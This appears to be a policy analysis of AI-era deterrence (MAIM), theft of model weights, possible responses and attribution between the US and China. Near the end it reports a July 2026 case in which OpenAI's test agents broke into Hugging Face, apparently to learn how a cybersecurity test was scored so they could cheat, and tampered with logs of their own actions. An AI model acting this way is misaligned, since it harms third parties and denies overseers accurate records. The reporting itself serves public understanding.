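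Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for AI dominance. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would want to disrupt the project, by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

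This system depends on spying, because a state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about. It also makes theft harder to prevent, because if foreign saboteurs can enter a network, foreign thieves probably can too. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights, chiefly against terrorists and other "rogue actors". Defences could in principle stop criminals but not a superpower, but a company that has just lost its best model to a superpower will not accept that.

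A discovered theft could therefore weaken MAIM, because the victim would improve its security, making its next project harder for the thief to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, where American hackers cannot get into China's isolated site and, six months later, the Pentagon is planning to attack data centres.

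### Watching, stealing and the critics

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Arnold, argues that the two countries cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but an unreliable guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly because DeepSeek had needed so little computing power. A rival might also miss a breakthrough that came too quickly, or one in any of the many laboratories it was not watching.

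Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and sabotaging what turns out to be an ordinary cloud-computing project. The United States might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it is too late. Closer spying would reduce these errors, but there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets behind it.

Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that states would need ways to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones and that AI might eventually help with verification. Arnold doubts that either government would make the distinction accurately and in time, and points out that the tools do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics by focusing on a narrower target, AI systems that do AI research with little human involvement. A ban on such systems would be clearer than a ban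 on superintelligence, but the evidence would be in a company's research records, so a spy looking for it would have to get even closer to the weights.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND (2025), examined the MAIM proposal and its comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. The comparison is flawed in an important way, because MAIM requires a government to strike first, against something a rival is still building, on intelligence that may be wrong. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

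Two of the three have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the race is dangerous largely because states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It calls for the United States to become resilient enough to deter conflict without having to disrupt its own technological progress.

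Resilience would also make a theft less alarming, because a country confident of surviving a rival's victory would have lower enmity in the race model's sense, even if it disliked the rival as much as ever. But resilience takes years to build, so it would not help a government that discovered a theft next month.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Stolen weights lose value over time, and every response has to account for that. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), many people in the industry think freely downloadable models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. A thief who steals a model already on the market may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download something as good. An unreleased model should keep its value longer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors need until July to approach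 what it had in January.

Some benefits of stealing a model last after the model is outdated. A thief that used a copy to triple its research speed for four months would complete a year's work and keep the results. This requires enough chips, which is why DeepCent gets less from Agent-2 than OpenBrain does. The thief could also keep exploiting any software flaws the model had found until somebody fixed them. Even when an old model no longer gives a state any advantage, it can still be dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it.

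### What the victim can still do

The victim can say nothing while it looks for the insider and the route the thieves used, or while it feeds the thieves false material, as the United States reportedly did after the Farewell leak. But France and the United States kept the Farewell leak secret for almost two years, and a stolen AI model would be badly out of date by then, so silence would be useful mainly for protecting the next model. It would also be hard to maintain, since the company's engineers would know about the theft and many would have friends at other companies.

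Nobody could verify a promise to delete the weights, so a victim protesting in private would have to ask for something more realistic, such as a commitment to keep them away from criminals and terrorists and to give a warning if they leak. The thief would have its own reasons to agree, since a leak from Beijing would be as dangerous to China as one from San Francisco. In *AI 2027*, officials believe that terrorists who obtained the weights of one later model might be able to destroy civilization. The victim might also tell the thief about dangerous behaviour it had found in the model. Many people in Congress would call that helping a thief, so the victim would probably have to do it in secret.

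A public accusation would warn other companies and might make foreign customers avoid products that the thief had built with the model. Customers would be most likely to avoid them if the victim could prove that they used the stolen model, for example with the secret passphrase that Banerjee suggested. An accusation would have little effect on the use of a copy in a military data centre, which has no customers. A careful investigation would make the accusation more persuasive, but the model would lose some of its value in the meantime.

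Sanctions on individuals or small companies would do almost nothing to limit use of the stolen model. Restrictions on chips could do more, because the thief needs chips for as long as it uses the model. New chip controls are one reason the gap in *AI 2027* seems likely to grow after August. But Washington had delayed DeepSeek's approved listing, and even a quick decision would not remove chips China already had. The United States had also already imposed some of the restrictions it could have threatened when it limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in November 2026 for other reasons.

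Ending talks on AI would show anger with little immediate harm to the victim, but would leave the thief with everything it took. It would also close the channel for asking the thief to keep the weights secure, while both countries would be running the same powerful model and might discover the same faults in it. If a president needed to show displeasure, cancelling a summit or a trade meeting would do less harm than cancelling technical talks, though after the Los Alamos scandal the technical exchanges were the ones that stopped for good.

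Sabotage is the only response aimed directly at the thief's use of the model. Hackers might damage the computers that run it, and a missile could destroy the building, but neither would delete copies the thief had stored elsewhere. The victim could gain a delay at most, and it would have to act quickly for the delay to be worth much, which would leave less time to confirm who was responsible. Sabotage would also increase the thief's fear of an American victory, and in the race model that fear makes the winner less careful.

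### If the United States is the thief

Most writers describe China as the thief, but American intelligence also has reasons to want unreleased or military Chinese models. It has less reason to steal other Chinese models, because developers there publish the weights of many of their best ones. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, partly because the Chinese state faces fewer restrictions on watching its own people.

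The leader would gain little speed by stealing a model worse than its own. It would learn what the laggard could do, which might prevent a false alarm. But if the laggard found out, the damage could be greater than when the laggard steals from the leader, because in the race model the danger grows with the laggard's fear. An American theft would frighten Beijing directly, whereas a Chinese theft would do so only if Washington retaliated.

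China would also have to guess what the intruders wanted. If Chinese engineers found American hackers in the computers that were training a new model, the hackers might have come to measure its progress, copy it or sabotage the training run. All three begin with the same break-in, and a well-known American strategy paper recommends being ready to carry out such sabotage.

Unlike Washington, Beijing could not cut its rival off from advanced chips, but it could restrict rare earths again or tighten the controls on AI technology that it proposed in October 2026. It might also publish an accusation, as it has done several times since 2022, although naming the stolen model could reveal a secret military project. A quiet protest would suit it better if it wanted to keep the model hidden.

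### An intruder that nobody sent

All of these responses assume that the victim knows whom to blame. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, but neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's own test agents were responsible.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
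| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The dates from 17 July onwards come from OpenAI's own investigation, as described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters reporting, says OpenAI and Hugging Face first discussed the breach around 20 July, and that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

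*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* (James, 2026) dates the start of the delay to the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI seems to have been unaware for most of that time that its models were responsible, and to have told Hugging Face within about a day of finding the evidence. This reflects better on its honesty than on its control of its own systems. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

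During the gap, outsiders could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about whose model was responsible. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or a freely downloadable one. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's admission, noted that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Nothing suggests that officials blamed China for the attack. But if they had announced a ban that week and cited the attack, they would have punished the wrong developers for something an American company had done.

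Asking who would benefit from breaking into Hugging Face would not have led an intelligence analyst to the agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

### Ten days between governments

If the same agents had broken into a Chinese AI company during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might have traced them to an American company that works with the Pentagon, and Beijing would probably have accused Washington of espionage. Washington would have asked its agencies, found that none was responsible, and honestly denied everything. A week later, the denial would have looked like a lie. Eisenhower's officials, by contrast, knew that their story about a weather plane was false.

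International rules give little guidance. Under norms that UN experts agreed on in 2015, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. In July 2026, neither the US government nor the company knew this was happening. Beijing could reasonably reply that a country whose companies test skilled AI hackers ought to know what they are doing.

A state that had stolen weights could also now point to a real case and claim that an experimental agent had escaped, and its rival would struggle to disprove it. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 agent transcripts to support its account, but a government is unlikely to give an adversary the records of its most advanced AI. Even the records might not settle the question, because METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in OpenAI's case had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

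The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 could help if they use it to ask about suspicious break-ins before making accusations. The answers would be of little use unless the government being asked could make its AI companies search their records quickly. An immediate denial should probably count for less than a promise to check, since OpenAI could have sincerely denied responsibility on 17 July.

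The faster AI is progressing, the more a victim loses by waiting to find out who stole a model before retaliating. If a stolen model keeps its value for three to six months, a ten-day wait takes up 6% to 11% of that time, and the government would lose very little. But *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which America's best models are speeding up research on algorithms 25-fold by August 2027. At that rate, ten days would equal about eight months of ordinary progress, and a president who was told to wait might act on a guess.
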